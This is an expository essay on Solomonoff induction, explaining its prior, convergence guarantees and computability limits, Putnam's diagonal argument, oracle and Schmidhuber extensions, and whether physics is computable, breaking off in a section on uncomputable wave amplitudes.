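# Uncomputable environments and logical omniscience as gaps in Solomonoff induction

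## How Solomonoff induction works and what it assumes

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops a program once its output disagrees with the data. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) proposed the method in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), where he acknowledged that he offered few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, made the idea rigorous around 1970, and Solomonoff published the central theorem in 1978. No computer can carry out the method in full because it requires running infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Researchers study it as an ideal standard for how well anyone could predict with unlimited computing time. Its value as a standard depends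 on its assumptions about the source of the data and about the predictor's own knowledge.

### The prediction task

A predictor receives an endless sequence of bits, one at a time. Before each bit arrives, it assigns a probability that the bit will be 1, based on the string x of bits so far. Restricting the data to bits loses little generality, because bits can encode anything a computer can store. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that other kinds of learning reduce to the same task. For instance, to classify a new mushroom as edible or poisonous, one writes out past mushrooms with their labels as a single sequence, adds the new mushroom's description, and predicts the label that comes next.

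The environment is the process that produces the bits, and it is described by a probability law μ, where μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x. Such a law is a *measure* if it gives the empty string probability 1 and if μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every x, so that the probability of a string is divided between its two continuations. A fair coin has the law μ(x) = 2^(−n) for every string x of n bits. A law that puts all its probability on the sequence 010101… is also a measure, and describes an environment with no randomness. Someone who knew μ and had seen x would predict that the next bit is 1 with probability μ(x1)/μ(x). The problem is to predict nearly as well without knowing μ.

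### Programs and their weights

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and unlimited memory. A *universal* machine can imitate any other Turing machine when its input begins with a description of that machine. Solomonoff induction uses a *monotone* universal machine, which reads its input and writes its output from left to right and never changes a bit it has written. One such machine, U, serves as the reference throughout.

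Suppose that coin flips supply U's input. The chance that the flips begin by spelling out a particular program p, with a length of ℓ(p) bits, is 2^(−ℓ(p)). Solomonoff's prior M gives each string x the probability that U's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summing over the minimal programs p that make U print a string beginning with x.

"Minimal" means that U would no longer print x if p lost its last bit. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, explains that this condition prevents double counting, because without it every longer input that starts with p would also count.

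Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, illustrate the effect of these weights with a string of a hundred 1s. A fair coin produces that string with probability 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), the same as any other string of that length. But if a 40-bit program prints 1s without end, that program alone contributes 2^(−40) to M, which is about 10^18 times the coin's probability.

To predict, one conditions on the bits already seen. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(1 | x) = M(x1)/M(x).

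For example, a simple, non-universal machine might accept only the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111. No program begins with another, and repeated coin flips always spell out one of the four, so their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1.

| Program | Output | Weight at the start | After seeing 0 | After seeing 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… | 1/2 | 4/7 | 0 |
| 10 | 0101… | 1/4 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
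| 110 | 0111… | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| 111 | 1111… | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The toy prior initially gives the first bit a probability of 7/8 of being 0. The bit is 0, which eliminates program 111, and dividing the remaining weights by 7/8 makes them add up to 1 again. The second bit now has a probability of 3/7 of being 1. It is 1, which eliminates program 0, the heaviest until then. The two remaining programs have original weights of 1/4 and 1/8, so M(01) = 3/8 and M(010) = 1/4, and the third bit has a probability of 2/3 of being 0 and 1/3 of being 1. Learning so far has only eliminated programs, so these two keep the 2:1 ratio they had before any data came in.

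### Programs that stall

If program 110 on the toy machine instead prints 01 and then runs forever without printing another bit, M(01) is still 3/8, because the program does print 01. But M(010) is 1/4 and M(011) is now 0, so their sum is 1/8 less than M(01). A function that can give a string's two continuations less total probability than the string itself is called a *semimeasure*. On a universal machine, for every string there are programs that print it and then print nothing more, so M is a semimeasure but not a measure.

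It would be natural to throw the stalling programs out beforehand. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain why this fails: no algorithm can sort the programs that compute a proper measure from those that do not. Solomonoff preferred to rescale. At each step his normalisation divides the probabilities of the two possible next bits by their sum, so that they add up to 1. In the altered toy case the third bit then has probability 1 of being 0. (Certainty of that kind is an artefact of having so few programs; the real M gives every finite string a positive probability.)

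Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means. Some read it as the chance that the sequence ends or, for an agent that acts in its environment, as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this reading and find it equally natural to read the missing probability as ignorance, which can be divided among the possible continuations in any way. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device and finds the "end of the universe" reading odd, since a bit sequence could encode the end of the universe like any other event. The dispute has limited consequences for prediction. Solomonoff, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, reports a 2008 result that the probability that no next bit appears, summed over all steps, has an expected total of at most k ln 2, where k measures the complexity of the law that generates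 the data, so very little probability is lost when that law is simple.

### M as a weighted mixture

Every program in the table has a fixed output, yet many environments are random. M covers these too, because a program can use part of its own input as a source of chance. Take a coin that lands 1 a third of the time. An opening stretch of input can instruct U to turn fair coin flips into flips with that bias, and the rest of the input then supplies the fair flips. Adding up the weights of all such inputs gives 2 to the minus length of the opening stretch, times the probability that the biased coin produces x. If one groups the whole sum for M in this manner, it becomes a weighted average of probability laws:

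ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, or description length. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and halts, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the law ν. The sum runs over every law ν that some monotone machine produces when its input comes from coin flips, including the defective laws that come from stalling. Solomonoff had also considered an average over computable measures only, but no algorithm can list exactly those, whereas one can list Levin's wider class. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, notes that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg shows that the two constructions yield exactly the same family of priors when taken over all suitable universal machines and all computable ways of choosing the weights.

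Each hypothesis on the list has a weight above zero. Hutter shows why this matters by contrasting M with the classical rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace, which starts from a uniform spread of belief over the unknown bias of a coin. After n results of 1 in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) that the next result will be 1. But it gives probability zero to the hypothesis that *every* future result will be 1, however large n is, because a single point in a continuous spread has no weight. In M, the hypothesis "always 1" starts with positive weight, and enough 1s will confirm it.

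Positive weights also give M the property on which its guarantees depend. All the terms in the mixture are positive or zero, so removing every term but one can only lower the total. For any law μ on the list, therefore,

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every string x,

where the constant c depends on the reference machine and not on x. This is *dominance*: M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. In the original toy case, the law of strict alternation gives probability 1 to 01, to 0101, and to every longer string of that pattern, and the toy prior never gives any of them less than 1/4. A string of a million bits does not weaken the bound. The inequality also limits M's regret against μ on each individual sequence, whatever produced it.

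Levin proved that M is, in this sense, the largest lower semicomputable semimeasure (defined below), and M itself belongs to the class it dominates. Sterkenburg argues that M predicts reliably because of this dominance, not because it gives shorter programs more weight. That seems right about eventual success, but the program lengths determine the size of the constant, and so how much data M may need before it predicts well.

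### The convergence theorem

Suppose that a computable measure μ generates the data. Let S(n) be the expected squared difference between the probability that M gives to a 0 at step n and the probability that μ gives to it, averaged over the strings that μ produces. Solomonoff's theorem, in the form that Hutter and colleagues give it, is

S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + … ≤ K(μ) · (ln 2)/2,

up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. Some statements of the theorem have K(μ) ln 2 on the right, Hutter's among them, because they add the squared errors for both possible values of the next bit.

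The proof starts from dominance, which implies, if we ignore the constant c, that the ratio μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds 2^(K(μ)). Its natural logarithm is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, however long x is, and so is the average of that logarithm over the strings that μ generates. Because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, this average is a sum with one term for each bit. Each term is the relative entropy between μ's prediction and M's, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. For a single bit, relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. The total squared error is therefore at most (K(μ) ln 2)/2, as the theorem states.

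If a law μ has a description of 100 bits, the total expected squared error of M's predictions over an infinite future is at most about 34.7. Each prediction that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such misses is below about 3,500. Because the expected total is finite, the predictions of M converge to those of μ with probability 1. If the source has no randomness and a short program, as with the binary digits of π, M soon gives nearly all its probability to the correct next bit. Hutter adds that no other method could do much better in general. A counting argument shows that for most laws μ, errors on the order of K(μ) are unavoidable.

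The theorem does not fix when the errors occur. Solomonoff inferred from the finite total that the error at each step must shrink faster than 1/n. Hutter and colleagues say only that it typically does so if the errors decline smoothly, since rare, late mistakes can still add up to a finite total. Solomonoff gave the example of a system that has answered many algebra questions and then does badly when the questions turn to linguistics. This is consistent with the bound because a law that covers both subjects has a longer description than a law for algebra alone. A user of the method cannot calculate how much more error the bound permits, because K(μ) is unknown and no algorithm computes K in general.

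### Degrees of computability

A quantity is *computable* if an algorithm can calculate it to any requested accuracy and then stop. For example, the fair-coin law, which gives each string of n bits probability 2^(−n), is computable. One can prove by a diagonal argument that neither M nor any other predictor that dominates every computable measure is computable.

The *halting problem* underlies much of this. It is the task of deciding, for any program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the algorithm on its own code and then did the opposite of what the algorithm predicted, making the prediction wrong. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that can always correctly determine whether a program will stop. Such a device could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even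 number above 2 is the sum of two primes, by determining whether a program that searches for a counterexample, and stops only if it finds one, will ever stop.

M(x) is not computable, but it can be approximated from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total each time a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls and converges to M(x), but one cannot tell at any stage how far it still is from M(x). A quantity that can be approximated this way is called *lower semicomputable*. With a halting oracle, one could compute M(x), because for any fraction q the oracle could determine whether a program that runs this procedure until the total exceeds q ever stops.

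M's predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because each prediction is a ratio of two rising totals. In the original toy case, suppose that program 110 is very slow. For a long time only program 10 has printed 01, so the estimated probability that the third bit is 0 is 1. When 110 prints 01, the estimate falls to 2/3. M's predictions are *limit computable*, which means that successive guesses eventually settle on the right value, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one, and nobody can tell when the guesses have settled. Leike and Hutter proved that no method can do better for M's predictions. Solomonoff's normalised version of M is also only limit computable. Removing every program that eventually stalls makes the computation harder still, and for some choices of universal machine the result is not even limit computable.

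Algorithms can at least approximate M, which people sometimes find reassuring. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) questions how reassuring this is, since an approximation to the predictions need not get closer at each step. Sterkenburg adds that anyone who wants a forecast has to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the forecasts come from a computable predictor, which lacks the guarantee for all computable sources. Without such a rule, the approximation can't be carried out in practice.

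*Chaitin's constant*, written Ω, is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin flips supply its input. The machine must be one on which no halting program is the beginning of another. Like M(x), Ω is lower semicomputable, since one can approximate it from below by adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p halts. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt. To do this, one runs all programs in parallel until the total reaches the number given by those n digits. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running will never halt, because its weight would push the total past Ω. Therefore, no algorithm can print the digits of Ω one after another. The digits are still limit computable, because one can read provisional digits off the rising total, and each digit changes only finitely many times.

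### The two assumptions

The convergence theorem assumes that the data come from a computable probability distribution, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) states the optimality of Solomonoff's predictions under this condition. The definition of M sums over what each program prints, however long the program takes to print it, so it assumes that the predictor knows every program's output, which is a form of what philosophers call logical omniscience.

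## Which environments the hypothesis class leaves out

The convergence theorem covers sources with a computable probability law, and the mixture behind M contains every lower semicomputable law. Almost all laws fall outside both classes, because there are countably many programs but uncountably many laws. Most of the excluded laws have no finite description, so nobody could state one as a hypothesis, but some can be defined in a single sentence.

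### Uncomputable data and uncomputable laws

A source can produce uncomputable data and still have a computable law. Suppose someone flips a fair coin forever. The chance that the flips match a given infinite sequence for n steps is 2^(−n), so the chance that they match it throughout is zero. Programs can print only countably many sequences, and the chances of matching each one sum to zero, so with probability 1 no program prints the flips. Yet their law is about as simple as a law can be, and M's forecasts converge to 1/2, the best possible forecast for a fair coin.

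The hypothesis class leaves out a source that emits the binary digits of Chaitin's constant Ω with certainty. Its law gives probability 1 to every prefix of Ω and 0 to every other string. An algorithm that computed this law could print Ω by checking, at each step, which next digit has probability 1, but no algorithm can print Ω. The law is not lower semicomputable either. Hutter (2005) notes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that a proper measure is always computable if an algorithm can approximate it from below. The probabilities of all the n-bit strings add up to 1, so once the rising estimates add up to 0.99, no single estimate can be more than 0.01 too low.

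All four combinations of data and law occur:

| Source | Data | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation, 0101… | Computable | Computable |
| Fair coin | Uncomputable, with probability 1 | Computable |
| All 0s with probability Ω, otherwise all 1s | Computable | Uncomputable |
| The digits of Ω | Uncomputable | Uncomputable |

The third source has an uncomputable law, but M soon predicts its output because each sequence the source can produce has a short program that prints it. M even dominates this law, although the law is outside the hypothesis class. Membership in the class is therefore enough for M to succeed, but not always necessary.

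M does fail to predict the digits of Ω. A sequence is Martin-Löf random under a computable distribution μ if it passes every algorithmic test for randomness under μ. Hutter restates Levin's theorem that this holds exactly when M gives each initial segment of the sequence at most a fixed constant times the probability μ gives it. The binary digits of Ω pass all such tests for the fair coin. M therefore gives the first n digits a probability of at most c · 2^(−n), so its total loss on them is at least n bits, less a constant. Giving each digit a probability of 1/2 would do about as well, while predicting from the true distribution would produce no loss.

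### Why random hypotheses add nothing to M

M's mixture yields exactly the same priors as the sum over programs, so including random laws as well as fixed sequences does not let M cover more than programs do. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves this by converting each form into the other.

Grouping the programs by how they begin, as in the biased coin example, turns the sum into a weighted average. For the other direction, we start from any such average whose weights an algorithm can approximate from below. Each semimeasure in it comes from some monotone machine T, and we can write the semimeasure's weight as a sum of powers of 1/2. A standard theorem about codes then gives a codeword of length k for every term 2^(−k), with no codeword the beginning of another. We then build a machine that runs T on the rest of its input whenever the input begins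 with one of T's codewords. This machine is universal, and its Solomonoff prior is the average we started from.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, use this result to answer the objection that it is restrictive to believe some program determines the environment. This belief leads to the same predictions as one spread over a much larger set of random environments. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) offers the intuition that random laws are averages of deterministic ones, so a mixture that already contains the deterministic laws gains nothing from adding random ones.

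A mixture over programs that print sequences can dominate the law of a fair coin only if the programs may keep reading random bits as they run. If each program instead printed one fixed infinite sequence without further input, the mixture would put all its probability on the computable sequences. A fair coin gives those sequences a total probability of zero, so the mixture could not dominate the coin's law.

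So the equivalence shows that Solomonoff induction does not assume a deterministic world, but the hypothesis class still excludes a source like Ω. Further layers of averaging do not add it, since *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that a weighted average over all Solomonoff priors, one for each universal machine, is itself a Solomonoff prior.

However, other priors have the same guarantees. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter also show that some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate all the others without being Solomonoff priors. Every Solomonoff prior loses some probability at every string, but it can be altered so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. The altered prior loses no probability at the first step, so it is not a Solomonoff prior, but it still dominates the whole class. They point out that the convergence theorem needs only dominance.

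### Putnam's diagonal argument

M is uncomputable, and no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern in the data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of inductive reasoning, which Putnam thought should both detect every such pattern and be computable. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof, which runs as follows with a small allowance for rounding.

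1. Take any computable predictor p. The aim is to build a sequence z, one bit at a time, that p never learns.
2. Given the bits of z so far, compute p's probability that the next bit is 1, to within 0.1.
3. If the computed value is above 1/2, make the next bit 0. Otherwise make it 1. Either way, p gave the bit that arrives a probability of at most 0.6.
4. Add the bit to z and go back to step 2.

Since p is computable, these steps are an algorithm, and z is a computable sequence. But p's forecasts never converge on it. At each step p loses at least log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.74 bits, while a program that prints z loses nothing. After a thousand bits p's regret is above 700 bits, and it grows without limit.

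Laplace's rule is a simple example of a predictor that the construction defeats. After k 1s in n bits, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of (k+1)/(n+2). Before any data this is 1/2, so the construction makes the first bit 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. It returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1, and the bits continue to alternate. The resulting sequence, 101010…, defeats Laplace's rule even though its pattern is easy to predict.

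The theorem shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence, but as the example suggests, another computable predictor can predict that sequence easily. Combining predictors computably does not remove the problem, because the combination is itself a computable predictor and so also fails on some sequence.

The same construction shows that no computable semimeasure dominates every computable measure. The predictor p gives the first n bits of z a probability of at most 0.6^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, while the measure that always produces z gives them probability 1. A mixture over all computable measures dominates them all, so it cannot be computable.

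### How M belongs to its own class

Levin's way around this argument has a parallel in the theory of computable functions. Suppose an algorithm could list all the computable functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … that return a whole number for every whole number. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no algorithm can list them all. The contradiction disappears if we also admit functions whose programs run forever on some inputs and so return no answer. Where fₙ(n) has no value, neither does g(n), so g and fₙ need not differ. An algorithm can list these partial functions, and one of them can simulate all the others.

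Semimeasures are analogous to partial functions. A monotone machine may stop producing output, and the probability lost when it does corresponds to a partial function's undefined value. An algorithm can list all monotone machines, and the average of the semimeasures they define, M, is lower semicomputable. M is therefore one of the semimeasures being averaged, and it dominates all of them.

This depends on the lost probability. A lower semicomputable prior that lost none would be a proper measure, and by Hutter's observation about rising estimates it would be computable, so Putnam's construction would defeat it. Hutter also compared seven classes of priors (semimeasures and proper measures at several degrees of computability) and found that only the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a member that dominates the whole class.

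M's forecasts, though, are only limit computable. Sterkenburg gives a more direct proof than Leike and Hutter's that no algorithm can approximate them from below. Suppose one could. We could then build a sequence that starts with 1s and continues with 1s until the algorithm confirms that M gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because "all 1s" is a computable sequence and M learns it. We then add a 0, followed by more 1s until the algorithm confirms another forecast above 1/2, then another 0, and so on. The whole sequence is computable, so M should learn it. But M gives 1 a probability above 1/2 just before each of the infinitely many 0s, which is a contradiction.

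Putnam's version of the argument requires a way to tell both when a forecast is low and when it is high. Sterkenburg's requires only a way to tell when it is high, which approximation from below would provide. So although M belongs to its own class as an assignment of probabilities to strings, its forecasts cannot be approximated from below.

### The versions of M in the arithmetical hierarchy

Leike and Hutter measured degrees of uncomputability with the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which sorts questions by the alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses needed to state them. "Program n halts" needs one clause, that there is a step at which the program stops. Questions of this form are at level Σ1, and a computer can confirm a "yes" by running long enough. "Program n halts on every input" needs two clauses, that for every input there is a step at which the program stops. This is a Π2 question,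 and a halting oracle cannot settle all questions of this form. Level Δ2 contains the questions that a machine with a halting oracle can answer, which are also the limit-computable ones. Level Δ3 contains the questions that a machine can answer with a stronger oracle, one that settles two-clause questions.

For each version of the prior, Leike and Hutter asked how hard it is to decide whether a given probability exceeds a given fraction.

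| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Forecast given a string |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1 | Δ2 |
| M, normalised | Δ2 | Δ2 |
| M without programs that stall | Π2 | Δ3 |
| M without programs that stall, normalised | Δ3 | Δ3 |

None of these questions belongs at a lower level, although Leike and Hutter proved this for the last two rows only for particular universal machines. The level jumps in the third row because answering the question requires finding out which programs stall. To prove this, Leike and Hutter designed a machine with a special program for each n. The special program prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program n on one input after another, printing another 0 each time program n halts. It prints forever if program n halts on every input, and otherwise it stalls.

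By design, the rest of the machine contributes equally to that opening string and to the string with all its bits flipped. Once stalling programs are removed, the two strings have different probabilities if program n halts on every input, and equal probabilities if it does not. A procedure whose guesses eventually settled on these probabilities would therefore also determine whether program n halts on every input, but every limit-computable procedure fails to do this for some n.

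This result is a reason to accept semimeasures. Leike and Hutter require an ideal model to be at least limit computable, because an ordinary machine cannot converge to a model that isn't. M and its normalised version meet this standard, but the version without stalling programs can fail it, even though it looks the cleanest.

### Adding a halting oracle

M fails on Ω because no program can print Ω. An obvious repair is to let every hypothesis consult a halting oracle. A program could then print Ω by using the oracle to check, for one fraction after another, whether the rising approximation to Ω ever exceeds it. A new mixture over all laws that are lower semicomputable *with the oracle's help* would contain the Ω source and learn it.

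A machine with a halting oracle can compute M's forecasts to within 0.1, and Putnam's construction then yields a sequence on which M never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 0.6. The new mixture would also contain this sequence as an environment and would learn to predict it.

Putnam's proof works whatever an "algorithm" may do, as long as the construction can do everything the predictor does. If one replaces "algorithm" throughout with "algorithm that may consult a halting oracle", the proof shows that every such predictor fails on some sequence computable with the same oracle. The functions computable with a halting oracle are exactly the limit-computable ones, so Hutter states the result without mentioning oracles, as the claim that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates every limit-computable measure.

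The new mixture has the same problem as M. It belongs to its own enlarged class, but its forecasts need a second oracle, which decides whether programs that use the first oracle halt. Programs that use the first oracle also have their own halting probability, a stronger analogue of Ω, whose digits none of them can print. One could give the hypotheses the second oracle too, and then a third, but Sterkenburg observes that both diagonal arguments, Putnam's and the one with runs of 1s, work at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

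As Hutter notes, every countable set of laws has a prior that dominates it, since one can give each law a positive weight. But the dominating prior takes more computing power than the laws themselves. Reflective oracles, which randomise where a fixed answer would be contradictory, offer a way round the diagonal argument for predictors that must reason about each other. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that every formally defined prior leaves something out.

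### Priors from machines that revise their output

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) enlarged the class without an oracle by letting machines edit bits they have already printed, which monotone machines cannot do. A sequence counts as describable if some finite program for one of these *general* machines prints it while changing each bit only finitely many times.

Schmidhuber imagines a universe whose apparent noise encodes the halting problem. The nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not. A general machine can edit its output, so it can produce this noise by writing 0 everywhere and changing the nth bit to 1 if the nth program halts. A machine that cannot edit its output cannot print this history, because it would have to fix each bit without a general way to determine whether the corresponding program halts.

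General machines are hard to build a prior on because some of their programs never stop changing the same bit. Schmidhuber proves that no general machine can determine which programs do this, even if its guesses only have to be right eventually. He therefore also considers a more restricted type, the *enumerable output machine*, which may edit its output only in ways that move it forward in dictionary order. If one reads the output as the binary digits of a number, that number never decreases.

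An enumerable output machine can print Ω by displaying a rising approximation whose digits eventually stop changing. To print the first n digits, it needs a program of on the order of log n bits, roughly enough to specify n, whereas a monotone machine needs about n bits.

Feeding coin flips to a universal enumerable output machine gives a prior that dominates M. Schmidhuber shows that, up to a constant factor, this prior is the universal member of the *cumulatively enumerable measures*, those for which an algorithm can approximate from below the total probability of all strings at or after a given string in dictionary order. The Ω source is one of them, because if Ω exceeds a given fraction, an algorithm will eventually confirm it. Schmidhuber's prior therefore has a bounded loss on the digits of Ω, while M loses about one bit per digit.

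Schmidhuber's prior learns Ω but does not dominate the source that emits Ω with every digit flipped, even though either sequence can be computed from the other. The flipped sequence is the binary expansion of 1 − Ω. A machine whose output rose towards 1 − Ω would be approximating Ω from above. Together with the usual approximation from below, this would make Ω computable, which it is not.

The comparison also weakens the case that M is special. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the probability of a string is the difference between two quantities that an algorithm can approximate from below, so the probability and the forecasts are limit computable. M's forecasts are also only limit computable, so a predictor can cover more sources than M at the same degree of computability. Schmidhuber's class is not the largest either, since Hutter points out that no largest set exists among those that some limit-computable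 semimeasure dominates.

### Whether M can still serve as a standard

Sterkenburg distinguishes two goals for a universal predictor. *Reliability* means converging on every source of a certain kind. A predictor that is reliable for computable sources is universal only if nature is computable, and the statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that he knew of no reason why nature should share the computational limits of statisticians. *Optimality* means doing nearly as well as any method we could use, which requires an assumption about our methods but not about nature.

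Optimality seems a safer aim, because a mixture that gives a rival predictor weight w has regret of at most log₂(1/w) bits against that rival on any sequence. A rival with a weight of 1/1,000 can gain at most about 10 bits, even on uncomputable data. But if we can use only computable methods, we can't use the mixture over all of them, because by Putnam's theorem it is not computable. To include M, we would have to count as usable exactly those predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures, and Sterkenburg finds nothing natural about that class.

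Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. If we required only reliability and not a usable method, he argues, a plain mixture over computable measures would serve as well as M, and its probabilities would sum to one. M could also be defended as the best available compromise, since it is nearly computable and its class is only a little too wide, but he answers that one could equally say it fails on both counts.

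Defenders of M usually accept that nobody can run it. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could be a "gold standard" for induction systems, and Leike and Hutter use the same phrase. Epistemologists similarly describe ideal norms of reasoning that no human could meet and ask how closely we can approach them. We can approximate M more closely by letting each program run for more steps.

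Sterkenburg has two objections. The first is that any computable predictor qualifies as an approximation to M, because one can choose a universal machine and a limit on running time such that the machine runs only that predictor's program within the limit. The second is that no computable approximation keeps M's universal reliability.

Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023 about two defenses of Solomonoff induction. When critics object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, defenders reply that the priors of different machines converge to the same forecasts as data accumulate. When critics object that M is uncomputable, defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that defenders cannot rely on both replies, because the approximations need not converge to one another.

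Putnam's construction shows how the forecasts of two computable approximations can fail to converge. For any computable approximation A, there is a computable sequence z that A never learns. A second universal machine can be chosen so that a very short program prints z, and a computable approximation B based on that machine can predict z well from the start. The forecasts of A and B then never converge on z, even though the full priors they approximate would both learn it. A defender of Solomonoff induction can keep the full prior, which converges but which nobody can use, or adopt a computable approximation and accept that its forecasts may always depend on the choice of machine.

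Sterkenburg's conclusion about *methods* is hard to resist, because it follows from Putnam's theorem if a method must be something a person or machine can carry out. M is still a gold standard in a narrower sense. Its loss on any string of data is at most that of any computable predictor plus a constant that depends on the predictor, and this holds whether or not anyone can run M. The bound helps less in choosing between two predictors, because anyone who has both can compare their losses on the data directly, and M's loss would be the same in each comparison.

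## Whether the physical world is computable

M cannot learn a source that emits the digits of Ω, but this matters in practice only if nature contains such a source. Physicists and philosophers have proposed several ways physics might be uncomputable, but few of them would give a predictor uncomputable data. Most concern questions that no stream of observations ever answers.

### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical versions

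In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition of calculation by rule. The original Church–Turing thesis is about human "computers", as people who did sums by rote were then called. It holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following rules, given unlimited time and paper. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, find the case for it more than sufficient, though short of a mathematical proof. Nobody has found a counterexample, and four separate definitions of computability from 1936 turned out to cover the same functions. But Turing's own argument rested partly on human limits, such as writing one symbol at a time, and other physical processes might not have those limits.

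Other theses do make claims about nature. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, sort them into three.

| Thesis | Claim |
|---|---|
| Original | A Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rule |
| Modest physical | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing computable |
| Bold physical | A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy |
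| Super-bold physical | A Turing machine can settle every question about the behaviour of any physical system |

The super-bold thesis implies the bold one, which implies the modest one. The original thesis could be true even if all three are false. Some writers reject this division. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) argues that the traditional strong thesis concerns digital computing by algorithm, so an analogue device that outperformed Turing machines would not refute it.

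The difference between the bold and super-bold theses matters most here. A program might predict the position of every planet at any date we name, although no algorithm can decide whether the solar system stays stable forever. Similarly, we can always simulate a program's next step, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts.

Sterkenburg argues that anyone who calls M's reliability truly universal commits to something like a physical Church–Turing thesis, which he finds hard to evaluate. The commitment is weaker than the bold thesis, because Solomonoff induction needs a computable probability law only for the *observations*, so the world itself could be continuous, random and full of undecidable questions. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), which uses Solomonoff induction in a theory of what an observer should expect to experience next, requires only that M succeed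 in our world. This requirement is weaker than Deutsch's version of the bold thesis, and much weaker than Konrad Zuse's idea that the universe is itself a digital computation.

### Real-valued constants and starting conditions

Physical theories describe the world with real numbers, and almost all real numbers are uncomputable. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini concluded in 2011 that most physical processes are uncomputable too, because they turn one uncomputable quantity into another. Copeland and Shagrir reply that a process can be computable even when its inputs are not. For example, a program can normally find the first ten digits of x + y from slightly more than ten digits of x and y, even if both numbers are uncomputable. By the standard definition, a function of real numbers is computable if a program can work out how accurate the input must be to guarantee a given accuracy in the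 output, and then compute the output to that accuracy.

This reply defends the bold thesis, but a predictor also needs the inputs. Whether an uncomputable input makes prediction worse depends on how fast its digits affect the data.

A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number has an uncomputable law, so it strictly violates the assumption of computability. But Hutter notes that n observations typically determine such a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so a million flips reveal only about ten binary digits of the bias. Some computable biases are arbitrarily close to the true one, and one that matches it to those ten digits will predict the million flips almost as well.

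Chaotic systems reveal digits much faster. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle that bounces between mirrors inside a unit square. Any error in its starting position doubles every round. To predict its position to within 1/2 after k rounds, one must know the start to within 2^(−(k+1)), so each extra round requires about one more binary digit of the starting position. If that position encoded Ω, a suitable instrument could read Ω off the particle's path.

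However, there would have to be a physical reason for the particle to start at exactly that position. If the start is drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the digits follow the fair-coin law, which is computable. Even if the particle has only one real starting position and chance plays no part, as a determinist may object, M's forecasts converge to 1/2 for all starting positions except a set of total probability zero. An uncomputable starting condition is a problem for M only if something other than chance selected it.

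### Waves with an uncomputable amplitude

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that a wave obeying the three-dimensional wave equation can start from a computable shape and reach an uncomputable height at a computable place and time. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (Boche and Pohl, 2022) connects this with the older fact that a computable function can have a smooth graph and still have an uncomputable slope at some computable point.

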